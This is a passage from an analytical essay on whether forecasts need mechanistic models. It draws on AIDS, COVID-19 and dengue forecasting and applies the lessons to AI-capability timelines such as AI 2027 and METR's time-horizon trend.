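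Epidemiologists already had a method that used this fact. Let *H*ₛ be the number of people infected in year *s*, and *f*ₖ the proportion of infected people who develop AIDS *k* years later. The number of new AIDS cases in year *t* is then:

$$A_t = \sum_{s \le t} H_s\, f_{t-s}$$

Studies of patients supply *f*, and surveillance supplies *A*. Backcalculation estimates which past infections *H* would have produced the observed cases, then uses the same sum to project future cases. It contains only part of a mechanism, because it doesn't model how people infect one another and so can't predict the number of new infections. This hardly matters for forecasts a few years ahead, because most of the people who will fall ill in that time are already infected.

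The failure is less damning for descriptive curves in general than it looks. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, a review of early AIDS forecasts, describes five extrapolations from the early and mid 1980s that used quadratic, cubic and logistic formulas. They put the cumulative total through 1991 at between 185,000 and 324,000, a range that includes the true figure. Someone choosing among the curves in 1987 could not have told from the case counts that Farr's was the one to avoid, but could have told from the survey and the incubation period.

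There is also a serious argument that Farr's law needs no mechanism to forecast well. In *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model, "Farr's Law" and SIR Compartmental Difference Equation Models*, Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016) showed that Farr's law closely matches an SIR model in which control steadily improves. If each generation of cases infects, for example, 10% fewer people per case than the one before, and the outbreak is too small to use up the susceptible population, then the growth ratio falls by 10% each generation, as Farr's law requires. The improvement could come from public health measures, fear or anything else, and Santillana and colleagues concluded that forecasters may not need to know the cause.

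That seems right for outbreaks that meet the two conditions. But the conditions come from the SIR model, and without it nobody would know to check them before using the law. In 1990, forecasters would have needed to check whether HIV transmission was falling by a steady percentage. Even if it had been, the projection would still have failed, because diagnoses trail infections by many years and the delay varies between patients, which spreads the decline over a longer period.

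### The 2020 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Thirty years later, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, fitted a curve of the same family to deaths from COVID-19. Its first forecast, on 26 March 2020, was for about 81,000 deaths in the United States over four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, describe how the model worked. The cumulative death rate *D* in each place followed the formula

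$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(a(t - t_0)\big)\right]$$

where *p* is the final level, *a* the steepness and *t*₀ the day on which daily deaths peak. The error function, erf, turns a bell curve into a running total, so daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rise. The model did allow for policy in one respect, because social distancing measures moved the date of the peak. IHME estimated the size of that effect from Wuhan, the only city whose epidemic had by then run its course.

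IHME's director, Christopher Murray, avoided a transmission model because, he said, the mechanistic models of the day had infections growing exponentially until everybody caught the disease, and "that's not what we saw in Wuhan". The institute also thought that such models relied on assumptions borrowed from other viruses. These were reasonable points in March 2020. But Wuhan had been under a strict lockdown since 23 January, and the bell curve applied the results of that lockdown to American states that had nothing like it. In early April, IHME added data from seven regions of Spain and Italy where daily deaths had peaked, but those regions were also under lockdown.

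IHME's forecasts went wrong quickly. The 27 March version gave a central estimate of 10,243 deaths for New York State and an upper limit of 26,444. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts with the deaths recorded. A 95% interval should miss about 5% of the time, but on each day from 30 March to 2 April, the count fell outside it in between 51% and 76% of states. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) reports a miss rate of 45.7% for New York State, across forecasts from one day to two weeks ahead.

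The IHME model's errors in forecasting next-day deaths are weak evidence for requiring a mechanism, though critics often cite them. Forecasting the next day's deaths doesn't require a theory of transmission, and a purely statistical model could have had well-calibrated intervals. IHME's April versions came much closer to good calibration, mainly because the institute widened the intervals. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central estimates.

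The longer forecasts are better evidence. The fitted curve's last forecast, made a few days before 4 May, was 72,433 deaths by 4 August. GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection* notes that more than 68,000 people had already died, which left about 4,000 deaths for the next three months. The curve had to fall as fast as it had risen, and states were about to reopen. IHME had warned from the beginning that its forecast assumed continued social distancing and that the epidemic would get dramatically worse if people relaxed, but the model had no way to calculate how much worse.

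According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), the White House and others used the projections in April and May to say that the country had passed its peak, and officials used them to justify lifting stay-at-home orders. The argument about actions applies here because they were deciding whether to end distancing based on a forecast that assumed it would stay in place.

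IHME changed the model twice. On 17 April it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves, their peaks two days apart, which allowed deaths to fall more slowly than they had risen. Findl and Suárez report that this new descriptive curve followed the deaths of late April and early May much more closely. On 4 May, IHME (2020) joined the fitted curve to a transmission model with terms for people's movements, testing, population density and temperature. The forecast of deaths by early August rose to 134,475, with a range from 95,092 to 242,890. IHME attributed the increase to rising mobility and the easing of restrictions in 31 states. The actual count by then was a little over 150,000, above the central estimate but well inside the range.

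Adding a mechanism did not help with everything. In Marchant and colleagues' comparison, the major revision of early May made short-term forecasts worse. Only 45% of states had next-day deaths inside the interval, and most of the misses were overestimates. This is roughly what we would expect from Holmdahl and Buckee's division of labour. The institute still moved further towards a mechanistic model. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that from late May it dropped the bell curves altogether and used flexible smoothing to prepare the death data for the transmission model. By October its team was publishing scenarios, in Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*.

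### The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline models

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within about two years. A supplement forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system better than the best human programmers at coding for AI research. One of the supplement's models extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for that work, and adjusted for progress speeding up.

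A pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a detailed criticism of the models later that year. The models included a 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even before AI began to help with research, and titotal's main objection was that neither theory nor data supported the function used for this growth. Choosing that function settles much of the forecast before the forecaster looks at any AI system. Suppose that a horizon now doubles every six months, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Three doublings take about 16 months instead of 18, which is hard to notice in noisy data, but ten take 39 months instead of 60. The doubling times add up to no more than 60 months however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite within five years.

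Two of the authors replied. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the errors found, and dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary but defended the general idea. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes much less new ability than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should get easier as tasks get longer. They also said that nobody can yet test every part of such a model, and that leaving out important factors for lack of data would make the forecast worse. They called theirs the "least bad" model of AI timelines available and challenged others to improve on it.

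Their argument about long tasks is the beginning of a mechanism, because it gives a reason for the curve to bend. But it doesn't say where the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast depends on both. Both sides of the dispute therefore want a mechanism. AI 2027 uses models that have terms with mechanistic names, such as the speed-up from automated research, but it sets many of the values by judgement. Nobody can check such a value against outside evidence until somebody measures what it stands for.

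Calling a forecast "least bad" is a fair defence against a critic who offers none, since people who must plan need some estimate, but it does not show how much weight the estimate deserves. The original medians for the superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028. An update posted before the reply to titotal gave 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25 to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Another forecasting group, using its own values in the same framework, had a median of 2032. Differences of this size between reasonable people using one model suggest that the inputs mostly determined the forecasts.

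The authors had the stronger argument on one point. A model in the supplement used scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and titotal objected that they had guessed when AI systems would reach the top of the scale instead of using a fitted logistic curve. They answered that a fit might level off at a score of 0.5, although reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0. Their answer is a plausibility check on a descriptive curve, as was the AIDS survey, which tested a projected total from a bell curve. It would therefore be too strong to argue that only mechanistic models allow outside checks. A final total or a top score can be checked because it means something whatever formula produced it, but a forecast with no ceiling may offer only a steepness to check, which usually has no meaning on its own.

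### When AI speeds up AI research

The clearest reason to want a mechanism in AI forecasting is that AI may alter the process that produces it. Let *h* be the time horizon, *g* the rate at which it would grow if people did all the research, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds that research up:

$$\frac{d(\ln h)}{dt} = g\,s$$

If *s* stays at 1, the logarithm of *h* rises in a straight line, like METR's trend. If *s* grows as *h* grows, the line bends upwards. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every six months. On the straight line, it reaches 640 hours after four doublings, which take 24 months. The same four doublings take about 21 months if each one makes research 10% faster, and just over 14 months if each one makes it 50% faster.

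Horizons measured while *s* was close to 1 contain almost no information about which of these will happen. More data from the same period would narrow the estimate of *g* but not of *s*. To estimate *s*, someone has to measure inside AI companies how much faster research goes with AI than without it, and whether other limits, such as computing power for experiments, become the main constraint once coding takes little effort.

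A forecaster who extends METR's trend line through a period of automated research is in the same position as the colleague who fitted an exponential to the invented city's outbreak. Both would see the data depart from the trend without knowing why, though AI capability would probably rise above the trend rather than fall below it.

Recent measurements are consistent with such a bend but don't establish it. Horizons have recently been doubling faster than they did on METR's trend from 2019 to early 2025. AI that helps with AI research would produce an acceleration like this, but so would larger budgets, better training methods or, to some extent, METR's change of tasks. An acceleration that comes from extra spending should fade when the spending levels off, whereas one that comes from AI doing research could reinforce itself. The trend line is the same in either case, so an analyst has to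 study the cause of the faster pace to know whether it will last.

### Can a wrong mechanism be worse than none?

The most important objection to requiring a mechanism is that a false account of the process may mislead people more than a curve fitted without any mechanism. Murray made a version of this objection in March 2020. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller makes a similar point in Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models*. He argues that theory helps people apply a model in new places, but that the model may misrepresent reality if its assumptions aren't based on good data. Kermack and McKendrick's model, which assumed constant rates, fitted the Bombay data well but hid the effect of the season. At the University of Illinois, a detailed simulation of campus life helped to justify reopening in the autumn of 2020. A week into term, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the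 simulation had projected by late November.

Detail can also do harm. If a model represents lectures, parties and masks, people are likely to use it to judge whether twice-weekly testing will make lectures safe, and an administrator may act on the result. People tend not to use a bell curve that way. Holmdahl and Buckee warn that published intervals usually reflect only one kind of uncertainty, and that modellers seldom show how uncertain they are that they have described transmission correctly. In May 2020 they listed immunity, asymptomatic infection and contact rates as unknowns that limited every COVID-19 model, and they thought the models were better suited to exploring possibilities than to making firm long-term predictions.

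Defenders of mechanisms can reply that a wrong assumption about a process is easier to find and replace. The Illinois team could identify their mistake, which was not expecting students who tested positive to ignore quarantine and go to parties. They could then add that behaviour to the simulation and see which measures still worked. IHME's first repair, by contrast, was to add 12 more bell-shaped curves, which improved the fit but still gave no way to study reopening. The defenders' reply is sound, but it is mostly about learning from a failure, which was little help to the students who had already caught the disease.

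The case for a mechanism survives this objection, but the mechanism has to meet a higher standard. Equations can justify a forecast beyond the data if researchers have measured their main constants separately, or at least shown that the forecast holds for any plausible value. The incubation period of HIV met that standard in 1990, but the speed-up from automated AI research in the AI 2027 models did not, because it was a judgement. Researchers can vary the speed-up in such a model to see how far the forecast date moves, which helps them decide what to measure next. Until they have measured the speed-up, the date deserves little more trust than one read off a trend line.

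## The case for judging curves by their forecasts

One way to decide whether to trust a model is to measure its constants separately. Another is to publish its forecasts, wait for the outcomes and count how often the forecasts were right. If the forecasting record is the test, a mechanism matters only if it makes the forecasts more accurate. Good forecasts can also come from recent trends, the experience of places that a disease reached first, and human judgement.

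A record of forecasts can expose mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. Kermack and McKendrick's equations, unmodified, implied that too few susceptible people remained in Bombay for another epidemic in 1907, yet plague returned. Anyone who had published that forecast would have learned that something was wrong with the model without first suspecting that the season mattered. A record can also help people who disagree about causes agree on which model to plan with, and in AI they disagree about most of the process. Even defenders of mechanisms seem to have little else to appeal to in the end, since few people would keep using a well-founded model to order hospital beds if a straight line consistently forecast better.

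Human judgement has a respectable record in forecasting epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared people's forecasts of influenza or COVID-19 with those of models. People tended to do better than the models on cases in all three studies, but in the two COVID-19 studies their combined forecasts of deaths did worse than the models' combined forecasts.

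The argument's weak point is that a forecasting record covers only the conditions and forecast range in which the forecasts were tested. Epidemiologists have by far the largest records, so theirs are the best for judging how much this matters.

### Scoring the COVID-19 forecasts

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where any team could submit weekly forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

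Teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers, so the hub needed a score that rewards a narrow range but punishes false confidence. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, the score is:

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l - y,\; 0,\; y - u)$$

The interval score for a forecast is the sum of two terms, and a lower score is better. The first term is the width of the range, and the second is a penalty for each death by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one team gives a 90% range of 80 to 120 deaths and another gives 95 to 105. If 100 people die, the first team scores 40 and the second scores better, with 10. If 110 die, the first team still scores 40, but the second scores 110, because each of the five deaths outside its range adds 20 points. The hub's weighted interval score combines the scores for many such ranges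 with the error of the central forecast.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead in up to 55 places, mostly US states. The baseline was a forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a margin of error taken from past weekly changes. Eighteen of the 28 models beat it. The hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible submissions each week, was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

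The leading individual models included both mechanistic and statistical ones. UMass-MechBayes, which has mechanistic components, had 37% less error than the baseline, and GT-DeepCOVID, a statistical model, had 25% less. The transmission model that IHME adopted after using bell curves had 21% less, though its 95% ranges contained the outcome only 59% of the time.

Cases were much harder to forecast than deaths. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) examined 51 models' forecasts of cases four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds of the models did worse than simply assuming that cases would stay at their latest level, which gave an average error of 48%. About a third did worse than extending the slope of the previous two weeks, which gave an average error of 54%. (The abstract of an earlier preprint swaps these shares,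 but that doesn't fit the published errors, since any model that beats 48% also beats 54%.) No type of model was best in every wave.

Cramer and colleagues suggest that deaths are more predictable because they lag behind other signs of an outbreak. Nearly all the models they evaluated used case counts. Even a purely statistical model of deaths can therefore use the delay of several weeks between infection and death, much as the better AIDS forecasts used the incubation period, but forecasters of cases have no comparable early signal.

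*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, reports similar results from the European hub for 32 countries over the year to March 2022. The ensemble did better than 83% of the individual models on cases and 91% on deaths. Its accuracy on deaths held up over four weeks, but its accuracy on cases declined with the forecast range. Beyond two weeks, Sherratt and colleagues advise relying more on the forecasts of deaths than on those of cases.

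Rankings like these don't isolate the effect of a mechanism, because some models forecast harder weeks and countries than others. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* attempts a fairer comparison, using 181,851 predictions that 47 models made for the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023. The raw scores differed by type of model, but after adjustment for country, date, forecast horizon and the state of the epidemic, mechanistic and statistical models had almost the same average accuracy. Few of the models were independent, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either type.

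### Why transmission models had so little advantage

A smaller study shows more clearly why a mechanism might add little over a few weeks. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, ran five models on the same data from six US states, forecasting cases one and two weeks ahead through the first year of the pandemic. Three were statistical. The other two used the renewal equation, a close relative of SIR:

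$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_{j} w_j\, I_{t-j}$$

Here *I*ₜ is the number of new infections on day *t*, and *w*ⱼ is the share of the infections a person causes that happen *j* days after they caught the disease. *R*ₜ is the average number of people each case infects under that day's conditions. The equation is mechanistic because researchers can measure *w* separately, by tracing who infected whom. Banholzer and colleagues used an average gap of 4.2 days between catching the disease and passing it on.

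The statistical models were at least as accurate overall. The best was a Gaussian process, which assumes that cases on nearby days are similar and learns how quickly the similarity fades. It had the lowest error in all six states, although its lead over one of the renewal models was not statistically significant for two-week forecasts. The statistical models were also better at predicting when weekly cases would jump by more than 25%, where we might have expected a theory of transmission to help most.

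The renewal equation can be used to calculate infections from *R*ₜ, but it doesn't predict *R*ₜ itself. One of the two models assumed that *R*ₜ would stay at its latest estimate. If *R*ₜ stays constant, infections soon grow or shrink exponentially, and a statistical model can learn that pattern without representing transmission. Two weeks covers only three or four rounds of infection, so in most outbreaks the number of susceptible people doesn't change much in that time. The SIR curve and the exponential agreed for a month in the invented city for the same reason.

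This comparison is limited because Banholzer and colleagues made the forecasts in retrospect, with corrected data, and didn't include full compartmental models. They also note that mechanistic models remain important for other purposes, such as working out the effect of vaccines. But their result refutes the broadest claim for mechanisms, that a forecast made without one deserves no trust at any range.

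Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, first tested forecasts where the mechanism was known to be right. They generated artificial epidemics from a compartmental model with 16 age groups, added noise, and forecast them one to four weeks ahead with a model built on the same equations. That model beat a simple baseline, as did a neural network trained to obey the equations. They then applied both methods to deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, deliberately leaving out lockdown and changes in people's movements. Both forecast less accurately than the baseline, though the network came closer to it.

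The equations helped when they described the whole process and did harm when they left out something that was changing. In a real epidemic, a forecaster doesn't know in advance which case applies. Past scores against a baseline are some guide, and for forecasts of the next few weeks they are a better guide than how plausible the equations seem.

### Forecasts a year ahead

The hub comparisons cover forecasts one to four weeks ahead. A few US teams submitted longer forecasts, but only two regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their error at 20 weeks was about three to four times their error at one week. Two teams are too few to show whether a mechanism helps at that range.

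Bowie and Friston (2025), in *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, claim much more for a mechanistic model of the UK epidemic. It has 60 constants, for things such as fading immunity and how long people isolate. They fitted it to the data available at the end of September in each of four successive years, ran it forward 12 months each time, and compared the forecast cumulative totals since February 2020 with the actual ones. The table gives the size of the error, ignoring its direction.

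| Data up to September | Cases, 3 months ahead | Cases, 12 months ahead | Deaths, 12 months ahead | Hospital admissions, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 2021 | 13% | 50% | 15% | 31% |
| 2022 | 0% | 64% | 12% | 57% |
| 2023 | 14% | 14% | 17% | 29% |

The accuracy in the 2020 row shows how well a model designed with hindsight can reproduce a year its designers had already seen. Bowie and Friston used the same model structure in every row, which they had reached by November 2023 after years of comparing versions against new data. Nobody had that model in September 2020, so the row does not test a long-range forecast that anyone could have made then.

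The 2023 row is almost no use for judging forecasts of cases. The UK had counted nearly 25 million cases by October 2023 and added only about 240,000 in the following year. An error of 14% in the total is about 3.5 million cases, nearly all of which must come from the model's fit to earlier cases.

The forecasts that Bowie and Friston published in advance are better evidence. Their 2022 projection put confirmed cases by October 2023 at 53 million, more than twice the actual total. The next one, from November 2023, did much better. It projected that winter infections would peak on 29 December at 494 per 100,000 people, and a later survey-based estimate put the peak at 538 on 19 December. It projected 14,940 registered deaths over the year, compared with an actual total of 14,023, and overestimated hospital admissions by about a fifth. It also projected more than twice as many confirmed cases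 as there were, perhaps because people had stopped reporting tests.

A mechanistic model did make some good forecasts a year ahead, which the hub record would not suggest, once the epidemic had settled down and was changing slowly. Bowie and Friston attribute their poor forecasts in the middle years to new variants and changes in behaviour. They compared their forecasts with the outcomes but not with a simple rule, such as expecting this winter to resemble the last. Such a rule might also have done well in a settled period.

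### The British Omicron projections

On 15 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread through Britain, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) projected that deaths in England would peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day unless ministers significantly tightened restrictions. Ministers left the restrictions as they were, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. The projection came from two university models, both mechanistic. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2025) blame SAGE's reliance on that one kind of model.

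Four days after SAGE's statement, Streicher posted a much simpler estimate. Omicron had already peaked in Gauteng, South Africa's most densely populated province. He took the peak in confirmed deaths there, multiplied it by 2.4 to allow for unrecorded deaths, and got a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the UK, or about 295 for England.

A plausibility check supported the same conclusion. SAGE's upper limits, 6,000 deaths and 10,000 hospital admissions a day, imply that 60% of patients would die. In England the proportion had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 32% and then 16% in the next two, and in South Africa it was about 9%. Dividing one upper limit by the other gives only a rough estimate, since the two may come from different runs of a model. Even so, a jump to 60% in a largely vaccinated country would have needed a good explanation, and the proportion in England turned out to be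 10%.

SAGE's defenders reply that these were worst-case scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, so a different outcome refutes it only if those conditions hold. Streicher and colleagues answer that the conditions did hold because ministers kept the restrictions, so the projection for that scenario became a forecast. They add that if 6,000 was a worst case, readers would expect the likely figure to lie between the limits, and SAGE should have warned them if it did not.

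Their answer is mostly convincing. A scenario also includes assumptions about how people will behave, and warnings can change behaviour. If people stayed at home that Christmas because of the projections, the projections would look worse than they were. But such caution reduces hospital admissions, and does not explain why the proportion of patients who died in hospital was so much lower than SAGE's upper limits implied.

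Streicher and colleagues are, however, judging their own model, and they chose the episode. Their worst-case peak of 295 was closer to the outcome than SAGE's lower limit, but it was still almost 50% too high. Because it had no lower limit, it would have counted as right for any peak from zero to 295. A fair test would score every forecast that they and SAGE made during the pandemic by the same rule. Scaling from another place also does not always work. IHME did something similar in March 2020, when it applied Wuhan's decline to American states. Gauteng was a better guide to England than Wuhan was to New York partly because neither Gauteng nor England was under a strict lockdown, and a forecaster has to know something about causes to see that this matters.

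Streicher and colleagues propose pluralism, which means running mechanistic and descriptive models side by side. Agreement between different methods gives more reason for confidence than either method alone. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and modellers should find out why before anyone acts. In December 2021, seeing estimates of 295 and 6,000 side by side would have led modellers to examine how deadly Omicron was, which hospital data could help to establish. SAGE did mention that South African patients were having shorter hospital stays, but set this aside because South Africa and the UK differed in age, vaccination and much else. Streicher and colleagues accept these differences but argue that SAGE should have estimated their effect.

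They offer the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium as an example of pluralism in practice. Its early forecasts were poor, and in the second wave it stopped making model-based projections and only monitored the data. By the third wave it was publishing short-term descriptive forecasts alongside longer mechanistic ones, and it judged the Omicron wave well. This is a single success in the country with the earliest data, so it can't show how much mixing methods contributed.

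*Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* similarly recommends that health agencies publish the forecast of the best-performing statistical or deep-learning model next to a mechanistic estimate of whether dengue transmission is rising. The hub ensembles instead merge all the forecasts into one. Merging usually improves accuracy, but anyone who sees only the combined forecast misses the warning that disagreement between the models would have given.

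Using several methods works as a check only if they can fail independently, and labeling one "descriptive" and another "mechanistic" doesn't guarantee that. To test whether infections in London were already falling before the first lockdown, Streicher and colleagues used the program EpiNow2 as their descriptive model. Banholzer and colleagues classify the same program as mechanistic. In AI, one of the *AI 2027* models extends METR's trend. If that model and the trend line imply similar dates, their agreement is weak confirmation, because both depend on the same measurements.

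### Trusting a trend of unknown cause

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the forecast hubs. Some of them argue instead that a trend deserves trust because it has lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), against people who dismiss rising curves by saying that every exponential eventually levels off. He agrees that they all do, and that the best way to predict when is to understand the process, as an epidemiologist can by estimating how fast a disease spreads and how many people are susceptible. For AI, he thinks forecasters understand some parts, such as the cost of data centres, but not others, such as why larger models keep getting better.

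For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning assumes that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is *a* years old, it will last at least *t* more years only if that share is no more than a/(a + t), so:

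$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a + t}$$

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes *a* about 7. The chance that it lasts another seven years is 7/14, or one half. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, which is the 22% he gives.

This is a strong reply to anyone who predicts a levelling-off merely because one must come eventually. Alexander lists forecasters who repeatedly predicted one too early, for solar power, falling birth rates and, in early 2026, AI. The 1990 projection of AIDS cases, which put the epidemic's peak just before the projection's publication, would fit on his list. He says anyone who expects the AI trend to stop short of some dangerous level must give either a model of the process or a reason for departing from the default. The demand for a mechanism therefore applies to forecasts of a slowdown as much as to forecasts of continued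 growth.

The rule is much weaker as a forecast. Its answer depends on when the trend began, which Alexander dates from its last change of shape. If the pace of AI progress changed in 2024, as the recent shortening of METR's doubling times might suggest, then *a* is 2 and the chance of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. Neither figure is the chance of a slowdown, because the change could also be upwards. People also probably haven't come across this trend at a random moment, because they began to watch it closely when it became impressive. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the assumed distribution would even mean for AI.

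Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how following a trend can also produce forecasts that are too low. On 14 January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a central guess of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That guess already allowed for faster growth, but by 5 March Cotra considered it much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

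The February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 prompted this change of mind, but it was very uncertain, and Cotra did not take it literally. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It no longer seemed plausible that AI systems would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

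METR's November figure, about a working week, suggests that the January median was indeed too low. But the figure is close to the January 80th percentile, and outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five. The March guess looks too high against the same figure. These comparisons are inexact because METR had changed its tasks by November, and one result isn't enough to tell whether Cotra's ranges are generally too narrow.

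### How much one trend can show

A 60% range, like Cotra's from 15 to 40 hours, should contain the outcome six times in ten. If a forecaster's ranges contain it only four times in ten, ten independent forecasts aren't enough to reliably distinguish them from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who would have four or fewer successes about 17% of the time. A hundred forecasts would be enough, but at one a year even ten would take a decade.

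The hubs collected many millions of predictions, and the comparisons above scored hundreds of thousands of them. The scored forecasts were far from independent, as Cramer and colleagues acknowledge, because neighbouring states and successive weeks resemble each other. But they covered many rises, peaks and falls over several waves in dozens of places, and each was made before its outcome was known. METR's trend is a single series, and most of its points were already known when Kwa and colleagues drew the line in 2025, so those points show that an exponential fits the past. Only the later points test it as a forecast, and they come from a few companies that use similar methods and buy similar chips.

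The series also lacks a turning point, so it can't show how well a method forecasts one, however many points lie on the line. Long steady stretches can make any method look good. The most accurate model in the comparison by Chharia and colleagues had an average error of 5%, against 31% for the next best, but its forecasts stopped after the second wave and covered no period in which cases changed direction. Even the US ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

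AI forecasters could build a better record by registering forecasts for several capability measures, with ranges, and scoring them by rules fixed in advance, as *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* did. METR's trend line would be a natural baseline. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat for COVID-19 cases, but almost any forecast would beat it for AI. A mechanistic model that repeatedly did better than the trend line would have earned some trust, and we would need a good reason to trust one that did worse. Such a record could show within a few years which methods work one or two doublings ahead. It would be much weaker evidence about forecasts for a period when AI does most of the research, because none of the scored forecasts would come from such a period.

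## Whether the data can tell one curve from another

A constant or the shape of a curve is identifiable if the available data can determine it uniquely. Bacaër's reanalysis showed that the weekly deaths in Bombay could not determine the constants of Kermack and McKendrick's model. That model was also wrong about the season, but the problem can be just as serious when the model is right.

### One growth rate, two epidemics

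Suppose that a new disease reaches the invented city and the SIR equations describe it perfectly. For a month, modellers count the infectious people every day and find that the number grows at a rate of 0.2 a day. In SIR the early growth rate is β − γ, so they have learned the difference between the infection rate and the removal rate without learning either one. Two very different diseases fit:

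| Infection rate β | Removal rate γ | Infectious period | R0 | Most people infectious at once | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a day | 0.3 a day | 3.3 days | 1.7 | about 94,000 | 68% |
| 0.3 a day | 0.1 a day | 10 days | 3 | about 300,000 | 94% |

On day 30, about 3,930 people are infectious in the first epidemic and about 4,000 in the second. The first number is lower because the first disease has infected a slightly larger share of the susceptible people, but the gap is less than 2%, and ordinary reporting errors would hide it. Even with the correct mechanism, the modellers can't say whether the peak will be 94,000 or 300,000.

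A separate measurement of the infectious period would settle it. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for ten days rather than three, the second row is right. The equations help here because, unlike a fitted exponential, they show that this is the quantity to measure.

### How a ceiling can stay hidden

The other example concerns the shape of a curve. A logistic curve starts out as an exponential and falls away from it gradually. If *h* is its present height and *K* its ceiling, dividing the logistic by the exponential that it first followed gives a simple result:

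$$\frac{\text{logistic}}{\text{exponential}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t - t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{h}{K}$$

The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling reached, so a curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. At that point e^(k(t − t₀)) is 1/9, so the exponential still has to grow ninefold, which takes about 3.2 doublings, before the logistic reaches its midpoint and its absolute growth starts to slow. The last column assumes a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates for AI time horizons.

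| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Early doubling times left before the midpoint | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 13 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who could reliably detect a 10% gap would therefore have about a year's warning. In practice the gap is even harder to see than in the table, because nobody knows the original exponential in advance. It has to be fitted to the same points, and its slope will change to match part of the bend, which makes the gap look smaller.

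Errors in measured time horizons are much larger than 10%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis, treating the human time for each task as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

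An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cannot hide a bend, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its shape. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that vary with task length are the ones to worry about. For example, if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and recent AI progress would seem to be slowing when it is not. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

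### Why epidemic turning points resist forecasting

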